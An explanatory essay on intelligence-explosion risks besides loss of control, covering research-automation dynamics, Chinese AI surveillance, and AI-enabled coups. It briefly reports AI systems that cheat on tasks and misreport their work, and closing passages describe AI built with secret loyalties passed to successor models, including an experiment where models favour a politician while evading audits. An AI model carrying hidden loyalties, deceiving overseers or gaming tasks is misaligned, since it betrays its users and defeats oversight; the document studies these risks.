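# Challenges of an intelligence explosion besides loss of control: concentrated power, entrenched regimes, the military balance and weapons that outpace defence

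## What an intelligence explosion is, and which challenges it raises besides control of AI

An intelligence explosion is a sharp speed-up of AI progress that would follow if AI systems took over AI research. Better systems would do the research faster, the research would yield still better systems, and progress that now takes years might take months or less. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine than people could. Good was speculating, but the leading AI companies now openly aim to automate their own research.

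Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion concerns whether people could keep control of the AI systems it produces, but other problems would remain even if they could. An AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals its developers or operators intend, whoever those people are. A ruler with millions of obedient, expert AI workers might no longer need anyone's consent. States that fell behind might attack before the gap grew, and new weapons could arrive before anyone had built defences against them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss these problems at length and argue that solving alignment would leave most of them unsolved.

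In their account, the intelligence explosion is the first of three explosions. Once AI does most research in other fields too, science and engineering would speed up, which they call a technology explosion. Robots could then build factories that build more robots, and physical production would grow very fast, which they call an industrial explosion. Each stage depends on the one before it, and there is less evidence for the later ones.

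### How AI research could speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Many inventions help their own inventors a little. The first successful office photocopier saved researchers trips to the library, including researchers who worked on photocopiers, but AI could take over much more of its developers' work.

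Their estimate of that workforce starts from OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the token count is off by a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate depends on the assumption that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's systems do, which may be wrong.

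More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists of innovation write this as dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where A is the quality of AI software, E is research labour, β measures how quickly good ideas run out, and λ measures how much output grows when more people work at once. If AI does all the research, E grows in step with A, and whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

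Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. With the average values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1, so the data are also consistent with a burst of progress that dies out.

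The formula leaves out several other things that could slow progress. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and if their experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software progress alone could not cause an explosion. Whether experiments must grow that way is unknown. Training data may run short outside fields such as mathematics and coding, where a system can check its own attempts. Some tasks may resist automation. Training runs also take time, sometimes three months or more. Ord shows mathematically that growth can head towards a vertical line on the chart only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero. If that time stays fixed, growth may still be faster than exponential.

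Besides the software feedback loop, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two others in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which run through better chip designs and through producing more chips. Both are slower because they require building factories.

### How far automation has got

The best figures come from AI developers. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. OpenAI's systems routinely do research tasks that would take its staff days, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) policy summary of the paper. Google reports using AI in almost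 all its coding and technical design.

These figures are shares of activity, on measures the companies chose, and do not measure the rate of progress. If AI writes four-fifths of the code but the remaining fifth has to wait for a person, that person's speed limits overall progress. The systems also still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their own work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot complete some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that some observers see the start of Good's loop, while others see better tools, comparable to the spreadsheet that replaced paper.

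A sharper test is whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating without additional people or computing power. The economists Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration this way in a July 2026 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. The loop already exists in part. By their analysis, productivity gains so far are too small to make it self-sustaining, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

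### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's larger claim is about technology as a whole. They estimate that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort, which grows by roughly 4% a year. The estimate multiplies two trends: the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold each year, or by 2,400%.

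That ratio compares growth rates, not amounts, and AI labour can multiply from a tiny base for years without much effect. The argument starts to apply at parity, when AI research effort equals that of the world's roughly ten million human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. Several of their inputs, from March 2025, are already out of date.

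| Input | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete | doubles every 7 months | has doubled about every 3 months since 2024 |
| Computing power needed to train a model of given ability | falls threefold a year | halves every 4.5 months, about sixfold a year |
| Price of running a model of given ability | falls about tenfold a year | falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task |
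| When AI handles very long tasks | month-long tasks in three to six years | months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, on a tentative extrapolation |

The first two rows show most clearly where newer data has superseded the paper, and in both cases the new data support it. The price range comes from work as old as the paper, so it widens the uncertainty more than it updates the estimate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in ten years. They use a close variant of the formula above, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 for the whole economy. In the long run, technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so 4% more research a year yields 1.25% better technology a year. For technology to improve ten times faster, research effort must first jump about 21-fold, because researchers working in parallel duplicate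 some of each other's work, and then grow 40% a year for a decade, a total increase of about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and no software loop appears, but AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after parity.

Research also depends on physical experiments, which could limit how much AI speeds it up. Cells divide at their own speed, drug trials take years, and particle accelerators are expensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fields such as mathematics and computer science could still advance quickly, and that unlimited thinking time would make each experiment more useful. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for physical limits, which still leaves a wide margin.

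A footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell describes a less favourable case, in which researchers do the easily divided work first and extra researchers soon have almost nothing useful to do until the next experiment finishes. A ten-million-fold increase in researchers would then barely produce the tenfold speed-up, and the authors concede that the case "no longer seems clear". The whole argument probably depends mainly on how much research can proceed in parallel. Historical data provide little evidence on this, since nobody has ever multiplied researchers on this scale.

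The industrial explosion also requires robots that can do nearly all skilled manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of a very drunk person. If robots become dexterous enough, a $100,000 robot working round the clock could replace about $250,000 of labour a year and pay for itself in under six months. Factories that mostly build more factories could double in number about every two and a half years. In the past, the supply of human workers limited this kind of growth, but robots would remove that limit.

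Economic growth could affect security in two ways. An economy a thousand times larger could build a thousand times more warheads, and governments that force high savings or ignore environmental rules might expand faster than democracies.

### What speeds up and what does not

Faster change causes trouble when some things speed up more than others. If everything sped up equally, including people, only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the uneven case asymmetric acceleration, and illustrate it by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times faster while people still think at their normal speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days in 1962, would last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to settle his response to the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a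 nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

Institutions follow their own timetables. US law requires the Food and Drug Administration to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. AI advisers could shorten some of these delays by drafting options or spotting errors, but they can't shorten a legislature's term or make frightened officials think ten times as fast.

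Uneven speed also matters between attackers and defenders. The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given technology and level of spending. It favours offence where a cheap attack gets past an expensive defence, and it can shift when a new technology helps one side sooner or more. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence in software to keep roughly the same pace, since AI can do both, although human procedures may slow defenders down. The balance looks worse in biology. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, delivered and injected. Faster progress could also help in fields that favour defence, where greater capability may make conflict less likely.

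### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important decisions of such a period grand challenges. They define a grand challenge as a development whose handling changes the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. They measure this on a scale that runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome.

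Nobody could measure 0.1% of that distance, so the threshold indicates what kind of thing counts. The definition is deliberately wider than the more familiar "existential risk", which covers threats to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A technology that let a dictatorship permanently seize 1% of all resources would qualify as a grand challenge. So would a global tyranny that a revolution had only a tiny chance of toppling. One can also apply the definition to the next few decades alone, so it doesn't require concern for the distant future.

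Their full list has ten entries: takeover by AI itself; highly destructive technologies; mechanisms that concentrate power; mechanisms that lock in values; AI agents and the moral status of digital minds; the governance of space; new competitive pressures; disruption of how societies reason; the chance of great abundance; and challenges nobody has foreseen. The cases that follow come mainly from four of these. Policing in China, coups, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and permanent regimes concern concentrated power and locked-in values. The American lead, missile defence and sabotage concern competition between armed states. Drones, software attacks and engineered pathogens are destructive technologies.

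In September 2026 Chan and colleagues sorted the dangers more coarsely. Their 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They describe three groups of risk:

- capabilities may grow faster than society can steer them or adapt;
- people may lose oversight and control of AI systems;
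- checks on power may erode within and between states, companies and branches of government.

On the third, they argue that such checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals might strike first to prevent it. A group with secret access to the best systems could target officials with persuasion. Later, an automated government would need fewer people's cooperation, which would make it easier to seize. The paper makes this case in a single paragraph, based on how institutions work, without measurements like those it gives for research automation.

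The authors note that AI may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would leave more time to prepare. Even then, experiments, supply chains and regulation may slow technological progress. AI could also speed up safety research, and the spread of capabilities to many actors could preserve checks on power. Olson (2026) stressed in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a report for the news site Axios, that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

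Their proposals for governments fall under three priorities. The first is visibility. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how fast capabilities grow, and outside auditors might work inside the companies, as American nuclear regulators' resident inspectors do at power plants. The second is the ability to steer and constrain AI development. The options include safety conditions for further development, isolated computing environments, ways to pause particular research workloads, international agreements that each side can verify, and a cap on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which GovAI calls a speed limit. The third is preparation, which includes emergency plans, government AI that obeys the law, and AI tools that let citizens detect and contest unlawful uses.

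Giving a government the power to slow research could itself concentrate power, because the government could use it against every company except one it favours.

### What AI researchers worry about

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable coding and research systems increasingly to themselves.

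The study's abstract lists the concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, yet the study found it in only six transcripts. One of those six participants described a winner-take-all contest in which the first to automate research gains permanent control over AI's future. By comparison, 18 participants said automated research amplifies every other risk, and 17 feared that it would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

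The sample may also be unrepresentative. The researchers invited 182 people and 25 took part, and those with strong views were presumably more likely to accept. Company researchers discussed explosion scenarios at work and mostly saw a clear path towards automated research. Academics were more doubtful, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being taken for a crackpot. Academics described a university culture that rewards criticism, while the more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

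MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a much larger survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Just over half gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The question covered only loss of control, so the answers don't reflect any fears about people misusing AI that obeys them.

### Could aligned AI solve the other problems?

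MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some challenges besides alignment need work now. The case against this is that a misaligned superintelligent AI would take over, making the other challenges irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve them, so work on them now is wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. The drug candidates that chemists search for by hand today will matter little once AI finds them in bulk, and advanced nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough that work on it can wait. They give five reasons why the argument fails for other problems.

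Some challenges arise before superintelligence exists. People who want power could use AI of middling ability to take over a country or an AI company. They would then own the superintelligence when it arrives, and they would be unlikely to ask it to restore the balance of power. This is the strongest reply because perfect alignment makes the problem worse, since the system would do what its owners want. It depends on whether AI of middling ability would be enough for a takeover, which the section on coups discusses.

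Other challenges come late, after the chance to prepare for them has passed. For example, machine-learning researchers can now refuse to work for a company that crosses certain lines, which would hurt the company because it needs them. They will lose this leverage once AI does their work. That seems right, but it shows only that the leverage is temporary. A bloc of researchers willing to use it would still have to form.

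Precedents are a special case of this. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, which shows that early rules can last, and bad ones could last just as long. But for most of that time hardly anyone could gain from breaking the treaty, so its survival is weak evidence that a rule would hold when breaking it would give a government a decisive advantage.

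The argument from time lags is stronger where law sets the schedule. Political terms usually run for years, so whoever holds office when the explosion starts may hold it throughout, and AI could hardly bring an election forward. Treaties also take years to negotiate, but AI could shorten negotiations, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves imagine AI diplomats brokering deals.

The last reply concerns the veil of ignorance, the period before anyone knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them, and so might agree now that the winner will share. After the race, the winner would have no reason to sign such an agreement. It may also have no reason to keep one it had already signed, since a state strong enough to dominate the world could break its promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse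 admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible. A government already confident of winning would also have less to gain from agreeing. The reply is stronger within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, and the existing courts and legislature could act on that agreement before anyone knows who the group would be.

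## Facial-recognition policing in China

Courts and legislatures can stop a small group from seizing power only if they are independent of it. In China one party already controls them, so the question is whether AI makes the party harder to remove. Economists have measured this danger best in China, because its police buy facial-recognition systems through public contracts. The systems bought in the 2010s were far weaker than anything an intelligence explosion would produce, so this evidence is about what modest AI can do for a ruler.

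### How surveillance entrenches a ruler

Protest threatens rulers partly because it grows. People are more willing to join an existing crowd, and each person is safer in a large crowd than in a small one. Surveillance can interrupt this growth at several points.

Police need data, such as camera footage, identity photographs, travel records and messages, and then have to match it to names. Facial recognition does this by comparing a face on video with a database of known faces. In August 2018 a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

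Once police have names and histories, software can estimate who is likely to protest next, for example because the person attended an earlier demonstration. Officers can then warn or detain that person before a crowd forms. Other people may stay at home without being warned, because they expect the cameras to recognise them. This deterrence takes little police effort, since it affects everyone who believes that the system works, even if it works badly. It also makes the system hard to evaluate, because people may stay away out of fear, because they are contented, or for an unrelated reason such as bad weather.

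### What the police bought, and when

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather, including rain, to test whether facial recognition helps China's government suppress unrest, and whether police contracts in turn help the firms that make the technology.

The study combines three sets of records. To measure unrest, it uses GDELT, a database of events extracted by machine from news reports, which lists 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, it uses 28,023 contracts between public-security agencies and facial-recognition firms, found among almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. To measure innovation, it uses the software that China's 7,837 facial-recognition firms registered with the government, as the law requires. Most of the analysis compares prefectures (administrative areas between a province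 and a county) from one quarter to the next.

Police bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 contracts against an average of 1.7. The standard deviation for unrest is large because a few prefectures had very many events, while the average was 2.4 a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

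Unrest and purchases could still have a common cause. A fast-growing city, for example, might have both more protests and more money for software. Weather helps to test this, because a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but gives police no direct reason to buy facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest, allowing the weather's effect to differ on days with unrest elsewhere in China. They then looked only at the part of unrest that these combinations predicted.

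This method gave a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But it splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24. The evidence for a real effect is good, and its size is probably closer to 0.24.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. Departments would have had little reason to reorganise their workforce around the technology if they had bought it only for show.

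### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

The effect of facial recognition on protest is hard to measure because police buy the software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make it look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how different prefectures responded to weather that favours protest. Such weather generally raised unrest, but less where police had already accumulated more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had accumulated both facial recognition and good cameras, while cameras alone had no measurable effect.

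In average weather, however, facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest. Prefectures with more of both technologies had more unrest in such weather, perhaps because places prone to unrest buy more of them. The study therefore shows that facial recognition dampens flare-ups, but provides little evidence that it reduces unrest in ordinary times. The main estimate is also imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the 5% level after adjusting for population differences.

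Several checks support a causal reading. The estimated effect of AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks is about a fifth as large and not statistically significant, which suggests that facial recognition is not merely a sign of a competent local government. Past unrest did not change how a prefecture responded to the weather, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. However, the technology was not randomly assigned. A prefecture that buys it may also detain more activists, and the effect of those detentions would then be counted as an effect of the software.

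Censorship could also distort the results, since the data count only events that reached the news. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so censorship probably doesn't explain the pattern. The data also don't show officials' motives for signing contracts, and the study explicitly avoids attributing China's political stability mainly to AI. A few hundred people demanding material aid are also a much smaller threat than a movement against the party. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether AI could keep a regime in power for good, which also depends on succession, war and the economy.

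### How police contracts help the firms

Unrest also benefited facial-recognition firms. Beraja and colleagues call a contract politically motivated if a public-security agency issued it after a quarter of above-median unrest. In the two years after winning their first such contract, firms produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and about five of these were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police work gives firms access to large amounts of video, and what they learn from it also improves the products they sell to shops and banks.

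The winning firms had not been producing more software than other firms beforehand, which counts against the possibility that better firms simply win better contracts. The police contractors also produced about ten more products than firms that won contracts from other government agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. That advantage fell to four products and lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for firm size and contract value. They argue that this adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. When they used the weather to identify places with unrest, the advantage was again about four products and was statistically significant.

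Police contractors also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, which the paper describes as a tripling. It found no sign that other facial-recognition firms lost out, but could not check whether talent and money had moved away from other fields.

Together, the results form a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases improve the industry, and better AI makes later unrest easier to contain. Spending on repression funded innovation in this case, although economists have long expected autocracies to innovate poorly because inventors fear that the state will take what they build. The study did not estimate whether the loop speeds up or settles down, so it is not evidence of a small-scale intelligence explosion.

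### Exports

Chinese firms also sell surveillance systems abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of them and American firms 215.

China and the United States differ more in who buys their surveillance exports than in how much they sell. China's surveillance exports were 22 percentage points more likely than its exports of other advanced technologies to go to an autocracy or weak democracy rather than a mature democracy. For American exports, the difference was close to zero. Mature democracies still bought more surveillance AI overall, with about 18 deals per country compared with 8 or 9 for the rest.

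Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy facial-recognition technology from China in years of domestic unrest. They did not buy more of other advanced technologies in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. In autocracies and weak democracies, the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions, which Beraja and colleagues measure mainly by how fair, peaceful and open to the opposition elections are. They found no decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that imported the same technology. These findings fit the idea that rulers buy the technology to stay in power, but they don't show that it caused the decline, since a ruler who has decided to crack down may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time.

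The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, so secret sales are missing. American firms might have more reason to hide sales to autocrats, but leaving the United States out of the comparison gave similar results.

### What language models add

Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a meeting, but not to learn what people said there. Governments have long been able to collect messages in bulk, but they needed people to interpret them, so they searched for keywords or focused on chosen targets. A keyword filter misses jokes and nicknames and flags harmless uses of a forbidden word. A language model can process the whole conversation and assess whether someone is complaining about the rent or organising a rent strike, without being given the code words in advance.

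There is stronger evidence that Chinese authorities use language models for censorship than for monitoring. For *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied procurement documents, corporate filings and job advertisements, and ran their own tests of Chinese models. They work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and their study was funded by the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group. They found that AI now does much of China's online censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. Chinese law requires internet companies to censor their own users, which has created a market for censorship tools that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell to smaller firms.

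They report that the government is developing systems to analyse public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, across text, audio and video, and has begun to test some of them. The stated purpose is to monitor and control communication in those languages. They also report that language models are being used in the justice system, and that the government is pressing courts to let AI recommend judgements and sentences.

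These findings are not equally strong. The evidence of censorship inside Chinese models is direct, because it comes from original tests of how they handle 200 politically sensitive images. A procurement document shows that an office wanted a system, and a company filing shows that a firm offered one, but neither shows how well the system works.

AI developers have a different kind of evidence, because they can see what their users type. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report OpenAI published in February 2026, describes a ChatGPT account that the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to CyberScoop, the person regularly used ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to harass and silence critics in China and abroad. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports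 that the user also asked for help discrediting Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT refused.

This is good evidence of a large campaign of repression, but the model's only documented role was editing. In an earlier case closer to surveillance, Morton, in *OpenAI blocks accounts tied to China’s surveillance and phishing efforts*, describes users with apparent links to Chinese government entities who asked ChatGPT to help design large-scale systems for monitoring social media. It is unknown whether anyone built those systems. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) attributes a campaign against American data centres to a Chinese network, but that campaign was propaganda, not monitoring. OpenAI can observe only its own users, and police with access to Chinese models would have little reason to run a surveillance system on an American one.

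### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo called the February operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Language models could reduce the resources such operations need, and a rough calculation shows by how much.

Suppose each of China's 1.4 billion people writes 5,000 tokens (about 3,750 words) a day in messages, emails and posts, a high estimate for most people. That makes 7 trillion tokens a day. If a small model could read a million tokens for $0.10, about the price of the cheapest commercial models in 2025, reading everything would cost $700,000 a day. That is about $260 million a year, or 18 cents per person. The same amount would buy about eleven Chinese surveillance-AI export deals at the median value of $22.5 million,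 based on deals whose value is known.

People could not do this work at any realistic price. At 250 words a minute, a reader would need 15 minutes for each citizen's daily output, so the state would need 44 million readers working eight-hour days. The table uses an assumed cost of $10,000 a year per reader. It also covers the cases where the state records speech, which adds 20,000 tokens per person per day, or uses a large model at $3 per million tokens.

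| Who reads what | Tokens per person per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, written messages | 5,000 | $260 million |
| Small model, written messages and speech | 25,000 | $1.3 billion |
| Large model, written messages | 5,000 | $7.7 billion |
| Human readers, written messages | 5,000 | $440 billion |

The figures leave out the cost of collecting and storing the messages, of microphones and transcription, and of the model's short verdict on each person. But prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, so the estimated model costs are probably too high. Even if they were ten times too low, a large state could afford to have a small model read everything its citizens write.

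Acting on the results would be more expensive. Suppose one person in 10,000 is organising a protest, and the model flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag almost all of the 140,000 organisers, along with 14 million other people. About one in a hundred of the people flagged would be an organiser, and no police force could visit everyone on the list. The state could have the large model reread the messages of everyone flagged, for about another $77 million a year. If that model were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, about half of the remaining names would be organisers. Two language models probably share many of their mistakes, though, so the real proportion would be lower.

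This calculation could apply in other countries too. Domestic surveillance is one of the issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and some people would accept close monitoring as protection against engineered pathogens.

### Objections

Evasion may protect a few careful activists from this kind of surveillance, but a protest movement has to be easy to find so that it can recruit strangers. Some people doubt that such surveillance can secure a regime, because citizens can encrypt their messages, cover their faces or write in allusions. Encryption helps only if the company that carries the messages cannot read them, and Chinese law requires companies to find and remove forbidden content. Minority languages used to offer some cover, because DeepSeek's models and most other commercial ones handle them poorly and companies have little reason to improve the models. According to Ryan and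 colleagues, the Chinese state is now paying for models that can handle these languages.

AI might also help citizens to organise. Beraja and colleagues cite research from many countries in which the internet and social media strengthened protest movements. A language model could translate appeals or plan logistics for people without an organisation behind them. In China, however, the state decides which models the public may use. A national standard requires developers to test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, and to exclude any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" content. This objection is stronger in countries where people can choose their models freely.

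Bad data is a more serious problem. People who know the state is watching hide what they think, which social scientists call preference falsification. Officials then overestimate loyalty, and any model they train on the data will too. East Germany's secret police kept files on millions of people, and the regime still collapsed within months in 1989. Some scholars also think news of local unrest helps Beijing see where local officials are failing. If so, suppressing unrest deprives the government of that information.

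When people hide their views online, prediction suffers most. Cameras can still identify their faces in a crowd, and the fear of being identified can still deter them. *AI-tocracy* measured the combined effect of all these steps, so its results are compatible with a system that predicts badly but identifies and deters well. They are also compatible with grievances building up unseen.

The best-supported objection is that rulers still depend on the people who run the system. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors in China and found that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement. Such people can be slow, corrupt or careless. For example, OpenAI learned about the "cyber special operations" because somebody pasted internal reports into a foreign chatbot.

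That dependence is shrinking, however. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the need for human reviewers, and the police departments studied in *AI-tocracy* already hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition. With fewer operators, fewer people could refuse an order, but each remaining operator has more power, including over the ruler if the ruler's own messages and movements pass through the same system.

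## How a small group could seize a state with AI

Chinese police still need people to run their surveillance systems, and anyone who wants to take over a state is likewise limited by the need for human supporters. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI in place of those supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, explains how this might happen. They believe that even established democracies are at risk. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Both were well beyond what existed when they wrote.

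### Why a coup needs many people

Even a dictator needs some people's support. In selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the selectorate is everyone with a say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. Suppose a junta needs 10,000 officers and officials out of a selectorate of a million. A supporter who defects to a rival has about a 1% chance of a place in the rival's coalition, so he stays loyal if the ruler pays him reasonably well. A president who needs half of all voters can't pay each of them privately, so does better to provide schools, courts and roads. Both rulers have to share something, because their coalitions could remove them. If machines did the work of the 10,000, the junta would only have to satisfy the people who control the machines.

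Coups also depend on what soldiers expect of each other. Davidson discussed this in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so most of them back whoever they expect to win. If an officer would suffer as much from joining a failed coup as from resisting a successful one, he will join when he thinks the coup is more likely to succeed than fail, whatever he thinks of the government. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army already supports them. Some gather the generals, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because the soldiers who prefer it don't know they are the majority.

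The same logic protects countries where soldiers expect each other to obey the constitution. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely saw even an attempt. Civilians can also help end military rule. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it gave way to a more democratic one.

An AI system's designers or operators decide in advance whom it obeys, so nobody has to persuade it to join a coup. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule that military AI must stay neutral in such a crisis could therefore help whoever controls the systems that don't follow it.

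### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if its developers openly build it to obey one person or a small group ahead of the law. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would hurt productivity. That system might later follow an instruction to build a secret loyalty into the next model, since doing so may not be illegal.

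Leaders have some justification for demanding that military AI obey them. The head of state often commands the armed forces, and today's military AI follows instructions while human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. Davidson believes the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military. But its text doesn't address robot armies, and he isn't confident that it forbids one loyal to the president.

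Replacing soldiers also requires robots that can do a soldier's work. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to under $1. But MacAskill and Moorhouse compare current robots to a very drunk person, which suggests that robots capable of soldiering are some way off. Office work is easier to automate, so singular loyalty will probably become a practical problem in ministries before the infantry.

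### Secret loyalty

An AI system with a secret loyalty is built to serve one actor's interests while appearing to work normally for everyone else. Forethought considers AI company executives the people most likely to install such a loyalty. Once AI did the company's research, an executive could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The army might buy one of these later systems long after the original tampering.

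Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report what they describe as the first experiment with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of an open model, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act on extreme views they already held if doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in no more than 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

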